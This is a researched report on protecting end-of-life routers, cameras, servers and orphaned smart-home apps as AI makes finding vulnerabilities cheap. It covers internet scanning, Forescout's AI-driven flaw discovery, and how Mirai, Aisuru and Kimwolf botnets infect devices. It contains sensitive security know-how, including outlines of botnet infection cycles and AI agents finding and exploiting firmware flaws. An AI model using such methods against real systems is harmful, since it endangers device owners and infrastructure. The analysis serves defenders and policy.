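# Protecting unmaintained internet-facing software when vulnerability discovery is cheap

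## What unmaintained internet-facing software is and how much of it is exposed

Unmaintained software is software still in use for which nobody issues security fixes, because its vendor ended support, closed, or never offered any. Much of it faces the internet, so anyone online can send it data. It runs on home routers, security cameras, network storage boxes and the servers behind websites. A device is called end-of-life once its maker stops issuing updates for it. Such systems were a security weakness long before AI made flaws easy to find. Because the people who wrote the software won't fix it, any protection has to come from somebody else.

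### How a system becomes exposed

A machine is reachable from the internet when it has a public address and runs a program that accepts incoming connections. Each program listens on a numbered port; web servers usually use 80 or 443. In most homes, phones and laptops share the router's single public address, so a connection request from outside stops at the router. The request gets further if the owner has set the router to forward a port, perhaps to watch a camera from work, or if a device has opened one automatically through a protocol named UPnP. The router itself may also accept outside connections, on its administration page or on a port that the internet provider uses to manage it remotely.

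A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make the software do something its owner never intended. An exploit is a program or method that uses the mistake. A common vulnerability in routers and cameras is command injection, in which the administration page passes text from a web request to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker can put a command where the page expects, say, a file name. A patch is revised code that removes the mistake. Patches for devices usually come as new firmware (the device's built-in software), which the owner often has to install by hand.

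Support ends in several ways. Large vendors tend to publish an end date. *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes the DSL-2640B, a D-Link home router whose support ended on 5 May 2013. When researchers found five new flaws in that model in 2020, D-Link announced that it would not fix them. Other vendors go out of business. Open-source projects often stop releasing updates without an announcement when their volunteers leave, and some commercial products end the same way. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home app with over 5,000 installs whose maker released it in April 2019, last updated it in April 2020 and never formally withdrew it.

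An unpatched system has a fix available that nobody has installed, while an unpatchable system has no fix and will never get one. In 2023 the US and UK governments warned that Russian state attackers were breaking into Cisco routers through a flaw that Cisco had announced, with a fix, in June 2017. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, describes the case in a 2026 essay on ageing technology. The Cisco routers were unpatched, and their owners could have installed the fix, whereas the owner of a DSL-2640B has no fix to install.

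Vendors sometimes patch a product after its end-of-life date, but do it badly, so it can be hard to say whether the product is still maintained. Wang and colleagues traced six flaws through D-Link's firmware and found 97 cases in which a model was affected by one of them. In 28 of those cases the model had received a working patch, and in another 17 it had received one that attackers could bypass. When they bought a D-Link DIR-818LW and tried to update it, one of the patch files on offer was identical to the file for a different hardware revision and would not install.

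Unmaintained systems fall into three populations, and a defence that works for one may be useless for another. The first is consumer and office devices, chiefly routers and cameras, which sit on home and small-business connections and whose owners seldom think of them as computers. The second is server software, such as old versions of PHP, the language many websites are written in. It runs mostly in data centres, where a hosting company runs the machine and a customer runs the website. The third is devices whose apps or cloud services are still in use after the vendor has gone. A smart plug or lock typically connects outward to its maker's servers and accepts no incoming connections, so a scan of the internet will not find it. But if the vendor lets a domain name lapse, anyone can register the name, obtain a valid certificate for it and collect whatever the app still sends. Kang and colleagues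 work through such a case, in which the data would include when the lights go on, whether the front door is locked and who shares the house.

### Why owners do not act, and who else could

Unsupported devices stay in use mostly because they still work. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, attackers used small-office routers, almost all of them long past support, to get into the systems of American water, power and communications operators. The routers kept working, and Aspen Digital observes that their owners likely never noticed. Buyers also do not always know that a product is out of support. Wang and colleagues found 40 end-of-life D-Link models still on sale at Amazon.

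An owner who did know would still have little reason to spend money, because attackers mostly use hijacked routers to target other people. They may add the router to a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that they direct through a control server, and use it to flood a distant website with traffic. Or they may sell the connection as a residential proxy, which relays strangers' traffic so that it seems to come from the owner's home. The owner would pay the full price of a new router, while most of the benefit would go to other people, which economists call an externality.

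In some cases, the harm falls on the owner or user. The DNSChanger malware used DSL-2640B routers to misdirect their owners' web traffic, and an abandoned app leaks its user's data. These people have a motive to act but lack the knowledge. The externality argument is therefore strongest for routers and cameras and much weaker for abandoned apps.

If owners will not act, several other parties could:

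- **Internet providers** carry the traffic and know which customer has which address. They can null-route an address, which means discarding all traffic to or from it inside the network (also called blackholing). They can also quarantine a customer, restricting the connection, usually to a page of instructions known as a walled garden, until the customer fixes the problem.
- **Web hosts** control the machines on which their customers' old software runs. They can apply virtual patching, blocking the requests that would trigger a flaw before they reach the software, which itself stays unchanged.
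- **Police**, usually with a court order and help from security companies, can seize a botnet's control servers and put a sinkhole in their place, a server run by defenders to which the infected machines then connect.
- **Vendors** can still warn owners, and some can still push an update. They are also the ones who hear first under coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling the vendor of a flaw in private and publishing it after a fix or a deadline.
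- **Regulators** can set support periods or order old equipment out of use. In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told federal civilian agencies to retire unsupported devices at the edge of their networks over the following year. The order does not reach households.

People usually measure such efforts by the remediation rate, which is the share of infected or vulnerable machines found clean or closed after a stated time. The rate can be calculated only if someone can count the machines.

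### How scans count, and where they err

Nobody keeps a register of exposed systems, so researchers send a connection request to every address and see what answers. The open-source tool ZMap made this fast in 2013. IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing schemes, has 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion, and a scanner should probe each one once, in scattered order to avoid overloading any one network. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) explains how the tool does this without keeping a list of the addresses it has already probed. ZMap works modulo the prime *p* = 2³² + 15. For certain numbers *g*, called generators, the powers *g*, *g*², *g*³ and so on, modulo *p*, run through every value from 1 to *p* − 1 exactly once before they repeat. ZMap picks a generator at random and reads each value as an address, so it needs to store only its current position. At 1.488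 million probes a second, the most a one-gigabit link can carry, scanning one port on every address takes under fifty minutes. Attackers can scan just as quickly, and between 2021 and 2023 variants of two botnets, Mirai and Medusa, included ZMap in their malware.

A reply shows only that something is there, so a second program opens a full connection and records the banner, a short text that gives the service's name and often its version. Search engines such as Shodan, Censys and ZoomEye do this continuously and let users query the results.

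Some errors push the counts up. Records go stale because home connections change address and cloud servers come and go. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, looked up 10,000 random addresses in five search engines and rescanned the results. About 10% of ZoomEye's records were accurate, 68% of Shodan's and 92% of Censys's. The researchers work for Censys and have an interest in that ranking, but the ages of the records support it, because some of ZoomEye's were more than three years old. Honeypots, which are imitation devices that defenders set up to attract attackers and study their methods, also inflate the counts. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) warns that scanners mistake some honeypots for real equipment, and some real equipment for honeypots.

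Other errors make the counts too low. Scanners can't see a device behind a shared home address unless a port is forwarded to it. In *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) therefore regard ZoomEye's totals for home equipment as a vast understatement. Some networks block scanners, and many services run on unexpected ports; only about 3% of web services use port 80. A single probe also misses about 2.7% of web hosts through packet loss, a very small error compared with the others.

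Counts of vulnerable machines are less reliable than counts of machines. The simplest method reads the version from the banner and looks it up in a list of known flaws. *Trust but Verify* (Huang, Griffioen and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with direct tests, which send harmless requests that get a telltale reply only from a vulnerable system. The researchers ran tests for 37 flaws against 104,930 internet endpoints, five times over three weeks in the summer of 2024. About 95% of the flaws that Shodan had inferred from banners were false alarms. One likely reason is backporting, in which a maintainer adds a fix to an old version without changing its number much, so a repaired server still looks outdated. An old version number is therefore weak evidence that server software is unmaintained. Many banners give no version at all. Shodan also runs direct tests for a few flaws, but these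 missed many vulnerable endpoints. For 10 of 17 flaws, Huang and colleagues found between 2 and 36 times as many as Shodan had.

### What the counts have found

The most complete count of end-of-life devices avoids part of this problem by identifying each device's model and taking its support status from the vendor. Wang and colleagues collected 894 end-of-life models from lists published by D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear. They searched for these models on ZoomEye about once a week from June 2020 to May 2021, and sent packets to the addresses it returned to check whether anything still responded. *An Empirical Study on the Insecurity of End-of-Life (EoL) IoT Devices* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2023), the final version of this work, covered a longer period and reported a higher figure for every total.

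| | 2021 preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Period of observation | ten months | more than two years |
| Active end-of-life devices | 2,166,088 | over 3 million |
| Active five years or more after support ended | 293,478 | over 1 million |
| Active and vulnerable | 1,172,443 (D-Link only) | over 2 million |
| Estimated attack traffic they could send | 2.79 terabits per second | 8.67 terabits per second |

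In the preprint, routers (1.11 million) and cameras (0.98 million) made up nearly all of the total. The total jumped when the researchers added models, but it did not fall over the ten months, so waiting for old devices to go offline looks like a poor plan. Of the 294 flaws the researchers collected for D-Link's end-of-life models, 182 became known after support had ended. The devices were concentrated in few products, with only 159 of the 894 models found online and three D-Link models (two cameras and the DSL-2640B) accounting for about a fifth of all the devices. A provider or regulator could therefore reach a large share of the devices without having to recognise thousands of products.

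It is fair to read these figures as showing millions of vulnerable devices, but a more exact worldwide figure would be guesswork. In a trial on ten models, between 24% and 70% of the ZoomEye records sampled proved correct, so the researchers rechecked addresses every week. But the weekly check counted any reply as a live device, even if the address had since passed to another household's router. Devices were classed as vulnerable if their model had a known flaw. The researchers did not test each machine, and some owners will have installed one of the late patches. The preprint's attack estimate is based on 8,636 devices with an average bandwidth of about 330 megabits per second, which is more than many home lines can send, so I think it is safer to treat the estimate as a rough indication than as a minimum, as the preprint describes it. On the other hand, the figures cover only three vendors,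 which are a small part of the market, and leave out devices behind shared addresses. Tay and colleagues later counted 1.88 million vulnerable end-of-life devices, which is of the same order, but their count also relies on ZoomEye and so offers limited independent support.

A much smaller study used scan data to measure routers' exposure, but the data could not show whether anyone still maintained them. *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* (Williams and Koch, 2026) examined 100 hosts, ten from each of ten countries, all with port 7547 open, which providers commonly use to manage customers' routers. The average number of other risky open ports per host ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 by country. With ten hosts per country, that is the difference between four open ports and ten, too few to rank the countries. A model trained to identify the higher-risk hosts reached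 a balanced accuracy of 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5, and it was trained on Shodan's own vulnerability labels, most of which come from banners.

Researchers looking for orphaned apps have to start from the app store. Kang and colleagues began with about 4.1 million Android apps and used a language model to pick out 95,058 that control connected devices. They classed 61,500 of these as abandoned by March 2025, because Google's store no longer offered 54,886 of them and the other 6,614 had gone two years without an update. Turnover is fast, since only 5,193 of the 37,783 such apps in a catalogue made about four years earlier were still on offer and up to date. The vendor of an abandoned app may still be in business. Twelve of the abandoned apps had more than 100 million installs each and came from companies such as Google, Huawei and Sony, which had mostly replaced them with something newer.

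The main finding, that 73.6% of the abandoned apps contain a software library with a known flaw, is shaky. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 52.5% of the matches between library and flaw were wrong. In another sample, a third of the apps did not control connected devices. If a third of all 61,500 apps don't, only about 41,000 remain. The researchers also found the same problem in 69.8% of a comparison group of 500 popular apps that were still receiving updates, so abandonment is unlikely to be the main cause.

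The finding about where the data goes is better supported. Of the distinct internet destinations the researchers could trace data to from abandoned apps, 40.8% were unreachable, on a blocklist or under new ownership, compared with 0.4% for maintained apps. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the maintained group, which consists of the most-installed apps from well-resourced makers, but the hundredfold gap is large enough to allow for that. An attacker might be able to claim an unreachable destination, but that does not mean one has. The researchers could trace data to any such destination in only 1,444 apps, or 2.3% of the total.

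## How cheap vulnerability discovery changes the risk to software nobody patches

A scan can flag only flaws that somebody has already found. Finding a new one in a router or an industrial controller used to take patient work by a specialist. This gave old equipment a little protection, because few people would spend months on a product its maker no longer supported. The effort required fell sharply during 2026.

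### What Forescout found, and at what cost

The most detailed figures come from the security firm Forescout, which tested whether AI models that anyone can use would find flaws in device software on a small budget. It published the results on 12 November 2026 (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the method more fully.

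Forescout examined ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device send and receive data over a network. Device makers usually buy or copy a stack instead of writing their own, so the same mistakes end up in products from many companies. These ten run in industrial equipment, medical devices and network gear. The researchers had the source code for some of them. For the rest, they had only the compiled version, which is much harder for a person to read.

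The researchers built their system from Anthropic's Claude models and existing security tools. Code scanners first searched for suspicious patterns, such as code that copies more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. The researchers had written the scanners' 32 rules with the help of records from earlier investigations. AI agents then examined whether an attacker could reach and exploit each suspect piece of code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and produce a test that triggered the fault, and the researchers guided it where needed.

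The automated process produced 362 findings, or 312 after the team removed duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of the 312, a little under a third. Sixty-six of the confirmed findings were new, and 52% of those are rated high or critical severity.

Inspecting the code cost $935 in model fees. Adding an estimate for the tests that ran the software brings the total to between $1,200 and $2,300, or roughly $18 to $35 for each new flaw. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation about 80. Forescout compares those 90 hours with about nine months of manual code analysis in its *Project Memoria*, an 18-month investigation in 2020 and 2021 that found 97 flaws in 14 stacks.

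Those figures leave out the work of building the system, for which the team had to write the rules, prepare environments for running the software and refine the agents' instructions. The model fees also leave out wages. At $100 an hour, having a person do all the validation would cost $8,000, several times the model fees.

The comparison with nine months somewhat favors the AI, because the rules drew on what people had learned from earlier manual work, but Project Memoria had already covered seven of the ten stacks, which should have left less to find. A speed-up of roughly tenfold or more seems a safe estimate, though the exact multiple isn't very meaningful.

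An attacker starting from nothing would have to build a similar system, but could then reuse it for about $120 to $230 in model fees per stack. An attacker can also skip much of the validation, because they need to confirm only one good flaw rather than 99.

Defenders gain less from the same discoveries, because every company that built a shared component into a product has to pass on the fix. Siemens has identified affected building controllers in its APOGEE, Desigo and TALON lines, and other vendors are still investigating. Some of the flaws are in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them. Vendors that still exist often don't produce patches either. SecurityWeek reported that of 422 vendors whose products might be vulnerable to the Project Memoria flaws, 81 had issued advisories and only 5.5% had produced patches. Ten of the 36 that confirmed they were affected said they would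 not provide patches.

### More finders and more flaws

Forescout's team knew embedded software well, so its results do not show what a novice could do. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Greg Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find, test and report a flaw in six hours. The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 active installations. A third party validated the report within a day, and nobody had reported the flaw before. It could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes, which makes it less useful for mass attacks than a flaw that requires no action by the victim.

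Otto had deliberately avoided abandoned software, reasoning that with a bug there, "nobody cares, and nobody is actually safer because of it." Other well-meaning researchers have the same incentive, since reporting a flaw in an abandoned product usually brings neither a fix nor credit. Attackers have no such reason to avoid these products, so the public record probably understates how many flaws in unmaintained software somebody could find, or has found.

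AI models got better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities within a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes another Forescout test, of 50 commercial, open-source and underground models. A year earlier, 55% of models had failed basic vulnerability research and 93% had failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, all of them completed the research tasks, and half could produce working exploits on their own.

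The security firm Claroty ran a test that comes closer to the case of old equipment. In *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes*, Zaltzman (2026) had an AI agent look again for three flaws that Claroty had earlier found in Danfoss refrigeration controllers, and the agent got from the firmware to full control in half an hour. The test followed attacks on supermarket refrigeration systems in France, though nobody has confirmed how those attackers got in. Finding a published flaw again is easier than finding a new one, but an attacker who wants to use a published flaw has to do much the same work.

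The public lists of flaws have also grown sharply. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights organisation, reports that the US national database held about 400,000 CVEs, the numbered records that identify publicly disclosed flaws. The records went back to 1988, but 13,000 of them, about 3%, had arrived in October alone, and the month was not yet over when the post appeared on the 23rd. The post also predicted that more than a quarter of the all-time total would date from 2026. That prediction looks safe, since *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's count passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the figure for 2025.

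These numbers can be misread. By 2 November, *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) was quoting a comment that applied the 3% to "critical" bugs, although CVEs range from trivial to disastrous. *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (anoni.net community, 2026) traces the "critical" label to the Foundation's post. It adds that part of the growth comes from two organisations cataloguing more flaws and backfilling old records. It also cites a count of entries in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list of exploited flaws, which gained 272 in 2026 up to 23 October, or about three for every thousand new CVEs.

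Bookkeeping cannot explain the whole rise, though. Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October (Dontje, 2026, *There's only so much code*). Many of the new flaws are also serious. Half of the AI-discovered flaws in a Google analysis allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine from elsewhere (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*).

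### Known flaws as a stock

Microsoft's customers receive fixes along with the news of the flaws. To see what the same pace of discovery does to a product without a maintainer, it helps to treat known flaws as a stock, like water in a tank. Let *K* be the number of known flaws in a product for which no fix exists, *D* the number discovered in a year and *F* the number fixed. Then

*K*(next year) = *K*(this year) + *D* − *F*.

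A maintained product can absorb a surge in *D* if *F* rises with it, but raising *F* is hard. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that tracks which flaws attackers use, followed a public ledger of 1,611 flaws that Anthropic's models had found. He counted 27 for which vendors had released patches by 21 July (Garrity, 2026), though the true number may be higher because Anthropic had not updated the ledger. For an unmaintained product, *F* is zero, so *K* can only rise.

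The danger also depends on how many units are still online. Suppose a router model has 100,000 units online and no known flaws on the day support ends, and owners retire 10% of the remaining units each year.

| Years since support ended | Units online | Known flaws at one discovery a year | Known flaws at ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 5 | 50 |
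| 10 | 34,868 | 10 | 100 |

Once anyone finds a flaw that lets an attacker take over the router, every unit still online is exposed, and the number exposed falls only as owners retire them. That number takes between six and seven years to halve if owners retire 10% of the remaining units each year, and a little over three years if they retire 20%.

The pace of discovery matters mainly because it determines when the first serious flaw is found. Suppose one flaw in five is serious. At one discovery a year, the first serious flaw arrives after about five years, when 59,049 units remain. At ten a year, it arrives after about six months, when nearly 95,000 remain. Those units then spend about 560,000 device-years exposed online in the slow case and 900,000 in the fast one, about 60% more. If owners retired 20% of units a year instead, exposure would be much smaller in both cases.

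The table's rate of ten discoveries a year cannot continue forever, because code that nobody changes contains a fixed number of mistakes. Dontje's title makes the same point about software in general. The supply may still last a long time. TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) reports that the head of Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, expects it to. Maintainers could in principle find and fix a product's old mistakes until few remained, but if the product is abandoned, cheap discovery means that most of its flaws become known while many units are still in use.

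*F* isn't always exactly zero, either. D-Link patched some of its routers after their end-of-life dates, and the Linux Foundation has launched Akrites, which will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical open-source packages that no longer have a maintainer. But Akrites will fix only the latest version of each package, so a camera that carries a ten-year-old copy gains nothing unless its maker builds the fix into new firmware, which the maker of an end-of-life camera won't do.

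The remaining option is retirement, which is slow. The number of end-of-life devices that Wang and colleagues tracked did not fall over ten months. News of flaws and attacks does not seem to make owners act faster. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, October 2026) describes a report which found that flaw disclosures and hacking campaigns had hardly reduced the amount of important infrastructure left online.

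### Whether old devices are already lost

This argument assumes that new flaws add to the risk. A sceptic could reply that attackers already break into old routers and cameras through old flaws and default passwords, so they don't need AI to find more. On this view, the imaginary router's first serious flaw was found years ago, and every unit has been exposed since.

Good evidence supports this view. Wang and colleagues classed over 2 million of the more than 3 million active end-of-life devices in their study as vulnerable to already public flaws. Attackers also keep using old flaws. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) reports that 46% of the flaws listed as actively exploited midway through 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. That figure covers all kinds of software, though, and a flaw from late 2025 was only months old at the time.

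If a home router still has its factory password, or its model has a well-known takeover flaw, an attacker can already do everything the device allows, so a new flaw adds almost no harm. It does make the router harder to defend from outside, because a filter that blocks attacks on the old flaw may not block attacks on the new one.

The remaining million or so devices in Wang and colleagues' count belong to models with no flaw on the researchers' list. Cheap discovery could expose an entire model at once, including devices whose owners changed the password and installed the last update. Attackers evidently still find it worthwhile to exploit additional flaws in consumer equipment. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) includes TOTOLINK, Tenda, D-Link, Netgear and Linksys among the makers whose products had flaws newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026. This suggests that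 the older flaws don't give attackers access to every device they want.

The objection is weakest for the kind of equipment Forescout studied. A building controller or a medical device may have a strong password and no widely known flaw in its own software. But a networking stack processes incoming data before anyone logs in, so a password may not protect against a mistake in the stack. Such equipment was protected partly by the work needed to find the mistake, and finding it now takes less work. An attack on this equipment may also do more damage than the loss of a home router, as happened with the refrigeration at the French supermarkets.

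Newly discovered flaws also add to the risk for most server software. A hosting company may have applied every patch for an old release of PHP until support ended, but those patches fix only the flaws known by then, not later ones such as the pair disclosed in October 2026 under the name PHP2Shell. Attackers also target servers most often. VulnCheck counted 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, of which 163 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and 68 were in routers and other devices at the edge of a network (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

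### What the 1% figure can show

The headline of Poireault's article suggests another reason for calm: attackers have used very few of the flaws AI has found. Garrity combined two lists of AI-discovered flaws, one from a research initiative at Berkeley and one of those credited to Anthropic. Of the 1,061 flaws listed, 14 (1.3%) were confirmed to have been exploited. The comparable figure for all flaws published in the first half of 2026 was 1.4%.

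With only fourteen cases, the margin of error runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The result is still useful evidence against the idea that the average AI-found flaw is unusually dangerous. Garrity concludes that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. Wider figures support this. The number of published CVEs grew by 45% over the previous six months, but the number of flaws newly known to be exploited grew by only 10%. About 200 flaws were known to be exploited within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers seem to have been limited by time or interest rather than by the supply of flaws.

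The figure is much less reassuring for software without a maintainer. Attackers have used AI-found flaws in products including Windows, the Linux kernel and the publishing platform Ghost, all of which receive patches. They have to exploit a flaw in such a product before customers install the fix, but they can wait years to exploit one in an unmaintained product.

Even now, flaws are often first exploited long after they become public. Of the 495 newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 (30%) had been public for over a year when the first evidence of exploitation appeared. Garrity began tracking Anthropic's discoveries only in April, and the results came out in July, so many of the flaws in the sample had barely had time to be exploited. Garrity acknowledges that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after publication.

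The sample also includes only flaws that somebody disclosed and credited to AI. An attacker who uses a model to find a flaw has good reason to keep it secret. Defenders who later detect the attack will record that the flaw was exploited, but they usually can't tell that an AI found it. The sample probably misses the largest share of AI-found flaws in abandoned products, where few researchers look for flaws to report.

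Even if attackers exploit only a small percentage of flaws, a product that accumulates flaws can face a large risk. Suppose each known flaw in the imaginary router has a 1.3% chance of eventually being exploited, independently of the others. One exploited flaw would be enough to expose every unit still online, and the chance that attackers exploit at least one is about 6% with five known flaws and about 48% with fifty.

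That calculation assumes the percentage holds steady as the number of flaws grows, but VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to published flaws fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026. If criminals can prepare only a fixed number of attacks, ten times as many flaws will mostly give them more to choose from. But much of that preparation is turning a known flaw into a working exploit, which half of the models in Forescout's test could already do unaided.

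## How botnets have recruited and used unpatched devices

Attackers usually exploit routers and cameras with malware that finds and infects devices automatically, then control the infected devices together as a botnet. In 2016, Mirai showed how much damage household equipment could do this way. Later botnets use the same basic method but infect devices in different ways and use them for different purposes.

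### How an infection runs

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al.) describes a cycle that later botnets broadly follow. An infected device, or bot, sends connection requests to random addresses, looking for devices that accept remote logins. When one answers, the bot tries a list of common passwords. (Newer malware often sends an exploit instead.) If a password works, the bot reports the victim to a server, and a separate program logs in, checks the device's processor type and makes the device download a matching copy of the malware. The new bot contacts a control server and scans for more victims while it waits for commands. Mirai also killed any rival malware it found and closed the login service it had used to get in.

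Each step gives somebody on the network a chance to intervene.

| Step | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | A bot probes addresses for an open port | The provider blocks that port for its customers |
| Entry | The bot tries passwords or sends an exploit | A filter drops the exploit on its way; web hosts can use virtual patching |
| Download | The device fetches the malware from a server | Providers null-route that server |
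| Control | The new bot contacts a control server | Providers null-route the server, or police put a sinkhole in its place |
| Use | The bot floods a target or relays traffic | The provider quarantines the customer, or the target filters out the flood |
| Reboot and reinfection | The malware disappears and another bot finds the device | A port block or quarantine stays in place until someone closes the way in |

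Only the first two interventions keep a device from being infected. The later ones limit the harm an infected device does but leave it open to the next botnet, which will use different servers.

Mirai ran only in memory, so rebooting a device removed it, but this gave little protection because the password stayed the same. The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how long a rebooted device would have stayed clean. The researchers monitored 4.7 million addresses, which received 116.2 billion Mirai probes in seven months, or about one per address every 12 minutes. Each login attempt used 10 of the 62 username and password pairs on Mirai's list. If the malware chose them evenly, about one attempt in six would have succeeded against a device with one of those passwords, so the device would have been reinfected after a little over an hour on average. The true average would be somewhat longer,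 because some of the probes were looking for other kinds of service.

### Mirai

Mirai's probes were recognisable because each connection request carried the address being probed in a field that normally holds a random 32-bit number. A random number would match the address only once in about 4.3 billion requests. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* counted 55.4 million addresses sending such probes. Because home connections change address, it estimated the botnet's size from the number of machines scanning at the start of each hour, which never went much above 600,000. Counting addresses would have exaggerated the botnet's peak about ninetyfold.

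The Mirai botnet appeared on 1 August 2016 and had 834 devices scanning within a minute. It had infected about 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. In September it settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Fewer than a third of the devices could be identified, and most of those were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infections.

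On 21 September Mirai hit KrebsOnSecurity, the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. The attack reached 623 gigabits per second. In October an attack on Dyn, a company that translated website names into addresses, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The attack commands also targeted PlayStation's servers, and Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was after gaming services that used Dyn rather than those websites. Over five months the researchers recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, many of them game servers.

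Mirai's author published its source code on 30 September 2016, and other people soon built their own versions. By the end of February 2017, researchers had collected 1,028 samples of the malware and found 33 separate groups of control servers. The operators fought one another, and 47 of the 484 control-server addresses were targets of Mirai attacks. Most changes to the code were small, often just new passwords to try. The botnet that attacked Dyn was the largest by one measure, though researchers found no sign that its operators had improved the malware.

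On 7 November, a blog post described a flaw in the service that internet providers use to manage customers' routers. By 26 November, Mirai variants were scanning for it, and total infections rose to their peak of 600,000. The attack caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which soon sent its customers' routers a patch, and infections fell again. The company could do this because its routers were still maintained and could update themselves. The researchers warned that hundreds of thousands of devices would eventually lose such support and that the risk would keep growing unless somebody took them offline.

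### From default passwords to known flaws

Aisuru, the most powerful of Mirai's successors in 2025, infected devices mainly through published flaws. *The Most Powerful Ever?*, a September 2025 report by XLab, the research lab of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, put its size at around 300,000 devices. The report lists 14 of the flaws Aisuru used, including three with CVE numbers from 2013. Default passwords also remained a weakness. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) described the infected devices as mostly routers, cameras and video recorders with outdated firmware, factory settings or both.

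Aisuru grew fastest through a compromised update server, rather than through passwords or flaws in the devices themselves. In April 2025, according to an anonymous source whose account XLab judged highly credible, a member of the group broke into the server that supplied firmware updates for Totolink routers. Any router that requested an update could then receive the malware, so following the standard security advice to install updates exposed owners to infection. The botnet soon passed 100,000 devices. Totolink later secured the server, but the botnet stayed at about 300,000 devices.

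By December, Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) put the number of infected machines at roughly 500,000, including some rented cloud servers. The largest attack had grown from 6.35 terabits per second in May to 29.7 in October, nearly 48 times the size of Mirai's 2016 attack on Krebs. Aisuru had only about twice as many machines as Mirai, so most of the increase must have come from more traffic per machine. Dividing the traffic by the number of infected machines gives about 60 megabits per second each for Aisuru and two or three for Mirai. The comparison is rough, because not every machine joins every attack and a second botnet may have contributed to Aisuru's. But faster home connections probably explain part of the difference, in which case an old camera can become more dangerous when its owner upgrades the connection.

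Aisuru's attacks typically stayed at full strength for only 30 to 70 seconds, which left little time to respond by hand. Blocking the attacking addresses was unreliable at first, since 74% of them were active for two days or less. The botnet then became more stable, and addresses that Cloudflare had seen before were producing nearly 87% of the traffic by 9 October.

Tarre (2026), in *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic*, reports that Aisuru also accounted for about a third of attack traffic on the backbone network of Arelion, an international carrier. The largest attacks have since become less common, which Cloudflare attributes to police action in March. Cloudflare counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second, although the total number of attacks rose (The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer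 DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026)).

### From flooding to relaying traffic

A botnet that only floods targets with traffic is idle most of the time. Its operators can earn more by also selling the infected devices' connections as residential proxies, and Aisuru's operators had begun to do this by September 2025. Aisuru's newer malware measured each device's upload speed and reported it to the control server, probably so that the operators could pick the best connections to sell. XLab thinks police pressure on cybercrime has increased demand for these proxies, since criminals want to hide where their traffic comes from.

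The same group built a second botnet, Kimwolf. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* (December 2025) describes malware that infects Android TV boxes, the small devices that stream video to a television, and restarts whenever the box is switched on. Most of the commands XLab intercepted were for relaying traffic. Over three days in November, however, the operators sent 1.7 billion attack commands, perhaps just to show off. XLab estimates that Kimwolf could produce close to 30 terabits of traffic per second, and suspects that it took part in, or even led, some of the attacks that Cloudflare attributed to Aisuru.

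XLab estimated Kimwolf's size by taking over one of its control domains, so that infected boxes connected to XLab's server. About 1.83 million addresses connected on 4 December, when other parties had shut down some of the operators' domains and more boxes were looking for a working server. XLab concludes that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. A box that changed address during the day would have been counted twice. However, two boxes in one home would have been counted as one, and the count missed many boxes that were switched off or using other servers. The estimate is therefore reasonable as an order of magnitude, and much better than XLab's total of 3.66 million addresses. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports more than two million infected devices, most of them unofficial boxes.

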